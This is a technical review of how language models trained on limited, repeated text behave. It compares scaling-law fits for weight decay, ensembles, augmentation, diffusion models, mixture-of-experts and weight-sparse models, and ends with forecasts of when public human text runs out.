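With 1.6 billion new tokens, the one-epoch laws give the 250-million-parameter model a loss of 3.07 at λ = 0.1 and 3.16 at λ = 1.0. If the model has only 200 million unique tokens and repeats them, the four-constant laws predict these losses:

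| Epochs | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 12 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 3.41 | 3.18 |

With stronger decay, the loss reaches its minimum at about 13 epochs instead of just under eight, and that minimum is 0.04 nats lower. For a run of only four epochs, weaker decay works slightly better.

According to the fitted curves, stronger decay works better above a compute budget that rises steeply with the amount of unique text. For 250 million unique tokens, with the best split between model size and epochs at each budget, λ = 1.0 overtakes λ = 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Among the four settings, λ = 1.0 becomes the best at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for 100 million tokens and at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for 400 million.

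Lovelace's team then trained the design that each law gave at budgets near and above the predicted crossover, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ for 500 million:

| Unique tokens | FLOPs | Design at λ = 0.1 | Loss (nats) | Design at λ = 1.0 | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350M, 6 epochs | 3.15 | 350M, 6 epochs | 3.13 |
| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700M, 5 epochs | 3.13 | 550M, 6 epochs | 3.08 |
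| 250M | 10¹⁹ | 3B, 2 epochs | 3.14 | 1B, 6 epochs | 3.01 |
| 500M | 10¹⁹ | 700M, 5 epochs | 2.92 | 830M, 4 epochs | 2.93 |
| 500M | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5B, 2 epochs | 2.90 | 2.5B, 4 epochs | 2.81 |

The two settings differ by at most 0.02 nats at the predicted crossovers, and the advantage of stronger decay grows at larger budgets. No pair of runs used a budget well below the crossover.

The runs also show that the recommendation to train for fewer epochs at high compute depends partly on weak regularisation. On 250 million tokens at λ = 0.1, the law's recommended number of epochs fell from six to two as the budget rose from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the loss fell by only 0.01 nats. At λ = 1.0, the recommendation stayed at six epochs, with all the extra compute going into a larger model, and the loss fell by 0.12 nats.

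### Larger models and ensembles on a fixed dataset

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss can go on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With λ at 0.1 and the number of epochs tuned for each model size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter model, and the best loss was 3.75 nats.

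They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size. The best λ was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The two smaller models did best with 16 epochs and the two larger ones with 8. The loss now fell steadily as models grew, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters.

This agrees with Lovelace's finding that larger budgets call for more decay, but the values of λ don't transfer exactly. In Lovelace's fits, the best λ for 200 million tokens switches from 1.0 to 3.0 at 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Kim's 1.4-billion-parameter run used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, close to that point, but the 600-million-parameter run did best at 3.2 with less than half as much compute. Kim's team also tuned the learning rate, and the best rates were at least five times Lovelace's fixed rate.

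Kim and colleagues trained models with the standard recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens to estimate how much text it would need to match the new loss. It would need 2.09 times as much data to match the measured loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 2.29 times as much to match 3.43, the loss extrapolated for an infinitely large model.

Ensembles of same-size models, trained separately on the same text with different random starting weights and data orders, did even better. An ensemble predicts a token by averaging the models' logits, the scores they give to each candidate, and converting the averages into probabilities. Three 300-million-parameter models combined this way had a loss below the 3.43 limit for a single model. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that text contains several features useful for the same prediction and each model learns different ones.

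The models that perform best alone do not make the best ensemble. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay, so that it overfitted more, lowered the estimated loss limit for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. Extrapolating both the number and the size of the models gave a limit of 3.17, equivalent to using the standard recipe with 5.17 times as much data. The largest ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much data. This measured figure is more reliable than the 5.17, which comes from fitting a power law to limits that were themselves estimated from power laws.

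An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of them. To avoid this, the team sampled text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new model of that size on the original and sampled text together. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained the usual way, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Training on samples from just one model of the same size also improved on the usual training, and roughly matched the 3.43 limit.

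The gains carried over to further training of an existing model, where weight decay did not help. An ensemble of eight copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, each trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained with the standard settings on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. This comparison overstates the value of repetition and ensembling, because the ensemble's members also used smaller batches. On the same 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and repeating the data then added 1.3 points.

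### A law for the best tuned loss

Lovelace's law describes one training recipe and takes the number of epochs as an input. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead models the lowest loss a model can reach on a given dataset once its epochs, learning rate and weight decay are tuned. Its formula contains no epoch count, so it cannot predict the epoch at which loss starts to rise.

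They tuned models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on each of four datasets with 100 to 400 million tokens. In the tuned runs, having less text raised the loss more for large models, since a small model cannot make full use of extra text anyway. The Chinchilla law misses this because it simply adds the size and data terms, the same fault that Videau's team found in one-epoch runs. Xu's law, SoftQ, likewise raises the sum to a power:

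L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how strongly the scarcer resource determines the loss. When ρ is large, the loss depends almost entirely on the larger of the two terms.

After fitting the laws to the three smaller datasets, Xu and colleagues predicted the losses on 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 nats for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law, which has the same number of constants. SoftQ also fitted Kim's runs better, with an error of 0.008 compared with 0.040.

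The fit is less reliable for much larger datasets. Its floor E is 0.306 nats, while Kim's fits put the floor between 1.89 and 1.96, so the two sets of fits would give very different forecasts for datasets of many billions of tokens.

### Changing the text on every pass

Another approach is to alter the text on each pass, so that the model never trains on exact repeats. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several such changes in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, training a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. They applied the changes only during training and tested the model on ordinary next-token prediction.

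One change corrupts the input by replacing some tokens with random ones or with a mask symbol, while the model still has to predict the original text. Another reverses half of the sequences, so that the model predicts the text from right to left. A third asks for a token up to five places ahead. In its best version, the target is still the next token about 64% of the time, and more distant targets are increasingly rare. These were the lowest losses, before a final reduction of the learning rate:

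| Change to the training text | Lowest loss (nats) | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% and predict ahead | 3.995 | 44 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking, perhaps because a mask shows the model where information is missing, whereas the model has to detect a wrong word from context. Combining random replacement with predicting further ahead did hardly better than no change at all when 15% of the tokens were replaced, because the replacements spoil the nearby context that the model needs for those predictions. With 5% replaced, the three changes together gave the lowest loss, after about four times as many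 epochs as the unmodified run needed.

Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value, so some of these gains would probably shrink with strong weight decay. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 41.0% to 42.9% for the best combination, and individual scores are noisy for a model this small.

A milder change is to split the same text into different tokens each time. Many tokenisers build words by merging common pairs of characters or fragments. BPE-dropout skips some of these merges at random, so a word that is one token in one epoch may be two or three in the next. Chai and Xiong tried it on 45-million-parameter models, skipping 5% of merges and testing every model with normal tokenisation. Compared with normal training, the loss was 0.021 bits per byte higher after one epoch and 0.010 higher after four, but 0.022 lower after eight and 0.154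 lower after 16.

Re-tokenising reduced the damage from heavy repetition but didn't make heavy repetition worthwhile. The loss after 16 epochs was still 0.054 bits per byte higher than after four, compared with 0.218 higher without re-tokenising. Turning re-tokenising off for the last fifth of training, rather than leaving it on, lowered the loss by 0.015 at four epochs or fewer but raised it by 0.038 at 16. Re-tokenised text also contains more tokens, which adds compute. These models trained without weight decay, so it is unclear how much re-tokenising adds to a well-regularised recipe.

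### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so every epoch gives it the same prediction problems. A masked diffusion model gets new ones. For each training sequence, a random number t between 0 and 1 sets the share of tokens to hide, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Its loss is

L = average over t of (1/t) · Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the hidden tokens xᵢ.

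With 1,000 tokens and t = 0.3, about 700 tokens stay visible and the model predicts the other 300. Dividing the sum by t scales it to the whole sequence. To generate text, the model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several steps.

Each pass hides different tokens from a diffusion model, so memorising a document's exact wording is less useful. But the model learns more slowly from new text, because on average it predicts only half of the tokens per pass. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, estimated that compute-optimal training of a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters takes 94 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion for an ordinary model under the Chinchilla law.

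Diffusion language models do worse than autoregressive ones after a single pass over the data, but in early comparisons they did better when the text was repeated. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) trained both for many epochs on limited data and found that the diffusion models reached a lower loss.

Ni's team also fitted a repeated-data law to more than 20,000 diffusion runs:

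L = 1535/N^0.42 + 54.2/D′^0.13

D′ = U · R^1.49 · exp(−((R − 1)/R₀)^0.40), where R₀ = 254 · U^0.39/N^0.55

D′ is the effective data, as in Muennighoff's law, but here it can fall, because the exponential shrinks as the number of epochs R grows. The loss therefore falls and then rises. The rise starts later with more unique text and sooner with a larger model.

For the 250-million-parameter model with 200 million unique tokens, eight epochs are worth about as much as 9.5 epochs' worth of new text. Repeated text can therefore be worth more than new text, which is plausible because the model learns from only about half of the tokens in each pass. The loss starts to rise at roughly 280 epochs, compared with 8 to 13 under Lovelace's laws for ordinary models.

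The law probably puts the turning point too late, since Ni and colleagues note that the fit tends to overestimate the best number of epochs and underestimate the best model size. They also cut off the second fall in loss that a few long runs showed. They dropped the loss floor because its fitted value was very small, and as a result the formula predicts losses that no model could reach on real text. Their best-known figure is that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs. This is a long extrapolation, and the run would take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

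### Diffusion against well-regularised ordinary models

The early comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both diffusion and ordinary models, which is far too weak for an ordinary model on repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens. At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With a much stronger decay tuned for the ordinary model, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The two kinds of model also had about the same loss at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

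Weak weight decay explains most of the original gap, and the remaining 0.06 nats is too small to settle whether diffusion is worse. The diffusion loss is an upper bound on the quantity that the ordinary loss measures exactly, so a diffusion model's true loss can be lower than the reported one. Xu's team also tuned the weight decay for the ordinary model and reused that value for diffusion. On the other hand, they reported the diffusion model's best loss over all epochs but the ordinary model's loss at the end of training, which slightly favours diffusion.

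Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, looked for the part of diffusion training that helps a model learn from repeated data. They trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. An ordinary model that predicted the next token from randomly masked input had nearly the same loss curve and benchmark scores as the full diffusion model. This suggests that the benefit comes from the masking and that the diffusion loss adds little.

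Simpler methods did better than diffusion. Averaged over six benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. An ordinary model with a weight decay of 0.5 scored 50.0%, and one with dropout, which sets a random 10% of feed-forward activations to zero during training, scored 51.3%. Gao and colleagues did not train the diffusion model with stronger decay or dropout, so they compared tuned ordinary models with an untuned diffusion model. Xu's runs suggest that these methods would have improved diffusion too.

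The held-out loss of Gao's unregularised model began to rise after about 28 epochs, but its scores on the two benchmarks tracked during training did not start to fall until about epoch 84. An epoch count chosen to minimise the loss predicted by a scaling law can therefore be too low for the tasks a developer cares about.

Masking still helps a little when weight decay is already strong. Xu's team trained ordinary models on each text twice per update, once intact and once with random tokens masked, and added the two next-token losses. This takes about twice the compute in training but doesn't change the finished model's design or the compute needed to run it. On 100 million tokens, it lowered the loss for every model size and all five random seeds, by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The largest benchmark gain, from 45.1% to 55.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions,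 means little because random guessing would score 50%. Using SoftQ to convert the lower loss into an equivalent amount of data, the team estimates that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data at 200 to 400 million tokens.

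## Sparse models trained on repeated data

Nearly all the epoch limits and remedies described so far come from dense models, but most large open models are now MoEs. Two studies from 2026 trained sparse models on repeated text, and their results seem to conflict. MoE models overfit sooner than dense models, while weight-sparse models, in which most individual weights are zero, keep benefiting from repetition for longer. A likely reason is that an MoE has many more trained weights than a dense model that uses the same compute per token, whereas a weight-sparse model does not.

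### MoE models overfit sooner

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, by Jha, Li and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington, compared dense and MoE models with about 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, counting repeats, so models of the same active size used about the same compute. The amount of unique text varied, so the models went through it 1 to 1,024 times. The main MoE design has 64 experts per layer, each a quarter as wide as a dense feed-forward layer, and sends every token to four of them. It has 244 million parameters in total at the smallest size and 8.5 billion at the largest.

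With no repetition, the MoEs had the lower loss. The dense models' loss rose slightly at 8 repeats and sharply beyond 64, while the MoEs' loss was already rising at 4. The MoEs still led at 16 repeats but trailed at 32. These are the results for the smallest size, in nats, averaged over 11 held-out text collections and five random seeds:

| Model | Total parameters | Loss, new text only | Loss, 32 repeats | Increase |
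|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82M | 4.81 | 5.48 | 0.67 |
| MoE | 244M | 4.46 | 6.32 | 1.86 |

The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.05, so the reversal is not noise. The MoE also learned the repeated text more thoroughly than the dense model did. Its training loss fell from 4.26 with new text to 3.17 with 32 repeats, whereas the dense model's fell only from 4.57 to 4.27. At several hundred repeats, training loss fell close to zero and held-out loss began to improve again after peaking, much as it did when Hernandez's team repeated a small subset.

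These losses are high. Lovelace's one-epoch law predicts about 3.3 nats for an 82-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text, but Jha's dense model reached 4.9 on web text. Differences in tokeniser and data probably explain only part of the gap. The models were probably undertrained, because the learning rate warmed up over 2,000 updates, about half of the run by the study's step counts. They also scored close to chance on the benchmarks. The direction of the effect is clear, but the repeat counts may not carry over to a well-tuned run.

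### The damage follows total parameters

Jha and colleagues raised sparsity either by adding experts of a fixed width or by widening 64 experts and activating fewer of them. Active parameters stayed at about 82 million in both cases, and overfitting grew with the total number of parameters. The two methods can give the same total. For example, 16 experts of quarter width and 64 experts of one-sixteenth width both give 114 million parameters.

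Xue and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2023 with T5 models. Their main MoE design has 16 experts in every fourth layer block and uses two per token. They trained MoE and dense models on the same repeated text, which makes the comparison a clean test of parameter count. An MoE with about 700 million total parameters overfitted almost exactly like a dense model with 784 million, although it needed only 39% of the FLOPs. An MoE with 2.4 billion parameters behaved like a dense model with 2.8 billion. In an appendix, they also tested MoEs with 4 and 64 experts and again found that more experts meant more overfitting, but the 64-expert version did not closely match a much larger dense model. They suggested that some weights in very sparse models may get too little training, in which case idle weights would contribute somewhat less to overfitting than active ones.

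Chai and Xiong's variable z, the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter, offers a numerical check. At 32 repeats, the models in the table had 50 million unique tokens. Using total parameters, z is

31 × 81.8 / 50 ≈ 51 for the dense model and 31 × 244.4 / 50 ≈ 152 for the MoE.

The ratio is 3.0, and the MoE's loss rose 2.8 times as much as the dense model's. If z were computed from active parameters, it would be the same for both models, and their losses should have risen equally. The agreement is looser for single text collections, where the MoE's loss rose between 1.6 times as much (code) and 3.9 times as much (web pages). For the dense model, the formula predicts an excess loss of about 1.4 bits per byte, or nearly 4 nats per token, which is about six times the measured increase. In these runs, z is therefore useful for comparing two models but not for predicting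 the loss of either.

### How much the token budget matters

Jha's team also trained the smallest models on 80 tokens per active parameter instead of 20 and saw almost the same response to repetition. Chai and Xiong found that models can tolerate more repeats when trained on more tokens per parameter, with the critical epoch count growing as the 0.24 power of that ratio. The two findings are compatible about when damage begins, because four times as many tokens raises the critical count by a factor of only 1.4, from 5.5 epochs to 7.7. Jha's repeat counts doubled from one run to the next, so a shift of that size would be easy to miss.

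The amount of damage is harder to reconcile. At the same number of repeats, quadrupling the tokens quadruples the unique text and cuts z to a quarter. Chai and Xiong's formula then predicts about a quarter of the excess loss, and Lovelace's four-constant law predicts about a third of the penalty, but no such drop appeared. This may be because the clearest damage in Jha's runs occurs at z values in the tens or hundreds, where models have memorised much of the text and a simple power law no longer holds. Chudnovsky's team also found that the token budget hardly changed the most damaging repeat count.

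Another of Jha's comparisons supports the same conclusion. Repetition seemed to affect the 200-million dense model more than one 80-million MoE and less than another, with 158 million and 244 million total parameters respectively. That fits a rule based on total parameters, but the dense model had 2.5 times as much unique text as the MoEs at every repeat count. At 32 repeats, its z is 48, compared with 98 and 152 for the MoEs, so z would predict less damage to the dense model than to either MoE. In this study, the total parameter count and the number of repeats describe the damage better than z does.

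All these MoEs were trained on very little text for their size. The largest had about 2.4 tokens per total parameter, compared with about 21 for DeepSeek-V4's largest model. StepFun's equal-resource experiment, described earlier, is closer to current practice. Its 7-billion-parameter MoE trained on 68 billion unique tokens about 4.6 times, which gives a z of 0.4. Repetition raised its loss by 0.005 bits per character. If a character is about one byte, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts an increase of 0.007 using total parameters and 0.001 using only the 20% that were active. Total parameters again give the better estimate, but the increase is small with that much text.

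### Filtered text and mixtures

Developers often repeat text because strict filtering leaves them with little. Jha and colleagues therefore mixed raw web text with the 2.4% of it that passed a filter, in five proportions from all raw to all filtered. At a given repeat count, mixtures with more filtered text gave a lower loss. The MoEs deteriorated at about the same rate on every mixture, but some dense models deteriorated faster when at least half of the text was raw. One pass over raw text beat 32 passes over the filtered text, and the researchers expect that a milder filter with fewer repeats would beat both.

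The pattern also held when the models trained on a single source, whether web pages, code, scientific papers or Wikipedia. In each case, the MoEs fell behind the dense models between 16 and 32 repeats.

Another set of runs mixed new web text with repeated code or scientific papers. With half the tokens from code and 8 repeats, for example, a model trained once on 800 million web tokens and eight times on 100 million code tokens. The loss on code rose with repetition in the same way whether code made up 10%, 50% or all of the tokens. The loss on web text got worse only when code made up at least half. The loss on scientific papers, unlike the loss on code, rose less with repetition when they made up a smaller share of the tokens.

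The researchers suggest that new text protects a repeated source when the two are similar, and that scientific prose is closer to web text than code is. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two pairs of sources, and the study did not measure their similarity. The code result matches what Apple's team found for scarce text in mixtures.

### Fixed routing and specialised experts

Jha's team proposed that experts overfit because each one trains repeatedly on the same small part of the text. In the main design, an average expert receives one token in 16, or about 3 million of 50 million unique tokens. If the router always sends the same tokens to the same experts, each expert trains on the same 3 million tokens 32 times, while a dense layer trains on all 50 million.

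The researchers first checked how stable the routing was. They ran checkpoints of each model on the same 16,384 held-out tokens and counted how many tokens kept the same top-scoring expert from one checkpoint to the next. In the smallest models with 64 experts, agreement was about 2%, the chance level, after 200 updates. It rose to about 60% by update 400, a tenth of the way through training, and ended above 95%. Repeating the data more made routing slightly more stable, up to about 32 repeats.

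Stable routing would do little harm if all the experts learned similar things, so the researchers measured specialisation by switching off one expert at a time in the finished model and recording how much the loss rose. Going from 1 to 32 repeats multiplied this increase by 1.1 in a model with 16 experts and by 2.3 in one with 128. The designs with the most experts, which overfitted most, also became more dependent on individual experts.

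This evidence is only correlational, and one result counts against routing as the main cause of overfitting. Dropout greatly reduced overfitting without making routing much less stable. (The study's text and one of its figure captions are inconsistent about whether routing became slightly less or more stable.) Dropout did reduce the harm from losing an expert, and Jha's team concluded that overfitting depends more on what the experts learn than on which tokens they receive. Adding random noise to the router's input (router jitter) had no clear effect on the loss, although the study does not show that the noise changed many routing decisions. Forcing the router to reassign tokens during training would test the role of routing more directly.

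### Dropout and output masking

Jha and colleagues tried seven ways to limit overfitting. Four of them helped substantially, and all four randomly remove part of a layer's output during training:

| Method | What it sets to zero |
|---|---|
| Dropout | Individual values in the output of every attention and feed-forward layer |
| Feed-forward output masking | A token's entire feed-forward or MoE output |
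| Expert dropout | Individual values inside each expert |
| Expert output masking | The whole output of one chosen expert for one token |

Each method used probabilities of up to 40%. Strong dropout raised the loss when there was little repetition but greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition. Feed-forward output masking helped a similar amount at high repeat counts and raised the loss less at low ones. With strong enough masking, the MoEs again outperformed the dense models, even at 64 or more repeats. No method reduced the loss to that of a model trained on the same number of new tokens.

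Weight decay, router jitter and limits on the size of each update made no measurable difference. The weight-decay result doesn't contradict the gains that Lovelace and colleagues found in dense models with a weight decay of 1.0, because the MoE study only tested values up to 0.4.

The right dropout rate also depends on the size of the model. In Xue's experiments, a rate of 10% raised the smallest T5 model's accuracy at filling in missing words from 61.7% to 62.9% when the training text was heavily repeated, but lowered it from 64.5% to 63.6% when the text was new. At 2.8 billion parameters, the same rate no longer fully prevented overfitting. Because an MoE overfits much like a dense model of the same total size, Xue's team used one as a cheaper stand-in for tuning dropout. They tried five dropout rates on the 2.4-billion-parameter MoE and then on the 2.8-billion-parameter dense model, and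 20% to 30% worked best for both. Tuning on the MoE and then training the dense model once would have cost about $18,000 in computing, roughly half the cost of tuning on the dense model.

### Scaling laws for weight-sparse models

Weight sparsity removes individual connections by holding their weights at zero. These weights need no multiplication and, in a suitable format, little storage, so N in these laws counts only the non-zero weights. S is the fraction of weights held at zero.

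Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted the first law of this kind. They trained T5 language models and image models as dense networks for the first quarter of training. Over the next half, they removed the smallest weights step by step until 50%, 75% or 87.5% were zero, and then trained the remaining weights to the end. Their law is

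L = (a · (1 − S)^b + c) / N^α + B/D^β + E

Sparsity changes only the size term, by the same factor for every model size. For a given number of non-zero weights, a sparser model has a lower loss because its connections were selected during training. A language model with 50% of its weights at zero matched the loss of a dense model with 1.6 times as many non-zero weights. This factor rose to 2.2 at 75% sparsity and 2.6 at 87.5%.

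The gain requires extra training compute because the model starts out dense and much larger than it ends up. Frantar's team found that sparse training is worthwhile only in long runs. For language models, 50% sparsity became the better choice at just under 3 times the Chinchilla-optimal training length if hardware could skip every zero, and at about 70 times if it could skip none during training.

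Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, showed that the scaling law for dense models also applies to sparse training if N is the average number of non-zero weights over the whole run. For example, a model that starts with 138 million weights and loses 80% of them at an even pace between a quarter and three quarters of the way through training ends with 28 million weights but averages about 83 million. The law therefore predicts the same loss as for a dense 83-million-weight model trained on the same tokens. Pairs of sparse and dense models matched in this way did reach similar losses. At equal training compute, pruning produces a smaller model of about the same quality, which takes less compute to run.

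Both studies used only text that was not repeated. Frantar and colleagues suggested that sparsity might be especially useful when text is scarce and has to be repeated, because they expected dense models to overfit.

### Dynamic sparse training on repeated text

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *When Data Is Scarce* with dynamic sparse training, which keeps the model sparse throughout training. Training starts with most weights, chosen at random, set to zero. At regular intervals, the method sets the smallest active weights to zero and activates an equal number of others, chosen at random and starting from zero. The share replaced each time shrinks as training goes on.

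The team trained 500 models on C4 web text with 520 million to 2.6 billion unique tokens, for 1 to 16 epochs. The models had 15 million to 960 million non-zero weights, and their sparsity S, the fraction of weights that are zero, ranged from 0% to 93.75%. Sparse models needed higher learning rates than dense ones, in proportion to 1/(1 − S), so the team adjusted the rate for each sparsity.

Their law starts from Muennighoff's, with discounts for repeated tokens and for parameters beyond the one-epoch optimum, and adds sparsity in two places:

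L = A · ((1 − S)^ε + P · S^μ) / N′^α + B/D′^β + E

R*(S) = R* · (1 + 1.82·S − 1.37·S²)

N′ and D′ are the effective numbers of non-zero weights and tokens. The fit gave ε = −0.01, P = −0.27 and μ = 0.85, so the size term falls as S rises, with shrinking gains. The constant for extra parameters, R*_N, has its own curve in S. These are the values implied by the fitted constants, next to Frantar's results for language models:

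| Weights at zero | Equivalent dense size, Frantar | Equivalent dense size, Wu | R* for repeated tokens | R*_N for extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0× | 1.0× | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.6× | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| 75% | 2.2× | 2.0× | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 87.5% | 2.6× | 2.2× | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 93.75% | – | 2.2× | 6.6 | 3.6 |

The two studies agree closely at 50%, although they made their models sparse in different ways. The table also shows why moderate sparsity works best on repeated text. Repeated tokens keep their value longest with 50% to 75% of weights at zero, but beyond 50% the model gets less and less from additional weights. (An appendix prints the two dense constants in the reverse order, but the main argument uses them as shown here.)

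The change in R* is useful but modest. After 16 epochs, a dense model has the equivalent of 5.3 passes over new text, and a model with half its weights at zero has 7.1. This difference lowers the data term by about 9%. For comparison, a tenfold increase in weight decay raised R* from 7.8 to 14.0 in Lovelace's fits. Wu's experiments don't show whether the gains from sparsity and weight decay add together.

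The law explained 98.2% of the variation in the runs used to fit it and 91.4% in held-out runs, which included models equivalent to dense ones with up to 7.7 billion weights. That is a reasonable extrapolation for a formula with 13 fitted constants. Like other effective-data laws, however, it could not reproduce a sharp upturn such as the one in the MoE runs.

### How much sparsity, and how much compute it saves

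Because sparse models have a higher R*, they do best with more epochs than dense models. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10²⁰ FLOPs, Wu and colleagues found that the best dense model has about 2 billion weights and trains for 8 epochs, while the best model at 50% sparsity has 1 billion non-zero weights and trains for 12. The sparse model therefore also needs less compute to run, if the hardware can take advantage of the zeros. For dense models, the fitted R* is below R*_N, the opposite of Muennighoff's result, which supports using larger models rather than more epochs.

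The best sparsity depends on the goal. For the lowest loss, with no limit on compute, the law recommends 45% to 50% for 1.3 billion, 13 billion and 130 billion unique tokens alike. For matching the best dense model as cheaply as possible, it recommends about 60% at 1.3 billion tokens and 70% at the two larger sizes:

| Unique tokens | Weights in best dense model | Non-zero weights in cheapest matching sparse model |
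|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2.6B | 0.68B |
| 13B | 27B | 6.9B |
| 130B | 320B | 71B |

The sparse models need 8 to 10 times fewer training FLOPs than the dense models they match. Refitting the law with one sparsity level left out each time gave reductions of 7 to 11 times. The rows for 13 billion and 130 billion tokens are long extrapolations, since the team trained models with at most 960 million non-zero weights on at most 2.6 billion unique tokens.

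The choice of baseline probably inflates the saving. The sparse model has to match the lowest loss that any dense model can reach, and a dense model with a slightly higher loss would need much less compute. Under the formula, more weights and more epochs always reduce the dense model's loss, so no finite size gives the lowest loss. The reported dense optimum must therefore reflect a limit on the search, and a different limit would change the saving.

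The FLOP counts also apply only if hardware skips every zero. Current graphics processors mostly can't skip scattered zeros, and Wu's team also calculated compute as if each sparse model were dense. This reduces an eightfold saving at 60% sparsity to about threefold, and a tenfold saving at 70% to about the same. Graphics processors can speed up some regular patterns, such as two zeros in every group of four weights, but these capture less of the benefit at high sparsity. Frantar's language models with three zeros in every group of four weights matched dense models only 1.6 times as large, compared with 2.2 times for freely placed zeros.

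### Why both results can hold

The explanation here assumes that a model's capacity to memorise depends on how many trained weights it ends up with. This is an interpretation that neither 2026 study tests, because neither trained both kinds of sparse model. Jha's MoE has 82 million active parameters but stores 244 million, and training adjusts all of them. A weight-sparse model with 244 million weights, two thirds of them zero, ends up with only 82 million trained weights, as many as a dense model with 82 million parameters. If the assumption holds, repetition should harm the MoE about three times as much as that dense model, and the weight-sparse model about as much as the dense one.

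Frantar and colleagues point out that the positions of the non-zero weights also hold some information, so a sparse model's capacity is somewhat larger than its number of non-zero weights suggests. Even so, the interpretation explains only why weight-sparse models suffer no extra damage, not why they get more from repeated text than dense models do. Wu and colleagues attribute this benefit to sparse training spreading updates over a larger pool of weights, whereas dense training repeatedly adjusts the same weights on the same text. Another possibility is that regularly removing small weights erases memorised details, much as weight decay does. Comparing models whose zeros move with models whose zeros stay in place would help separate these explanations.

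The results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Up to 16 repeats, Jha's MoEs had a lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters, and they lost this advantage only at 32 repeats. Wu's runs stopped at 16 epochs, so they do not show whether weight-sparse models would keep their advantage at 32.

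## What the laws imply for forecasts of AI scaling

Large training runs use more text every year, and the supply of good human text grows much more slowly. Forecasts of when the text will run out depend on scaling laws, which predict how many tokens a run of a given size needs and how much a repeated token helps.

### The stock of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on. It also includes repetition, multiplying the stock by two to five because Muennighoff's results suggested that models can train on the same text for several epochs. The team's 2022 estimate was only about 10 trillion tokens. Evidence that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated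 sources, such as books and scientific papers, raised the estimate by a further factor of five.

The team expected developers to reach the limit of this stock of 300 trillion tokens between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence. A compute-optimal run on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, which they expected in 2028. The Chinchilla rule of thumb gives a similar figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock suits a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training compute (6ND) is 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. Developers who train smaller models on more text would run out sooner, by 2027 if they overtrain fivefold.

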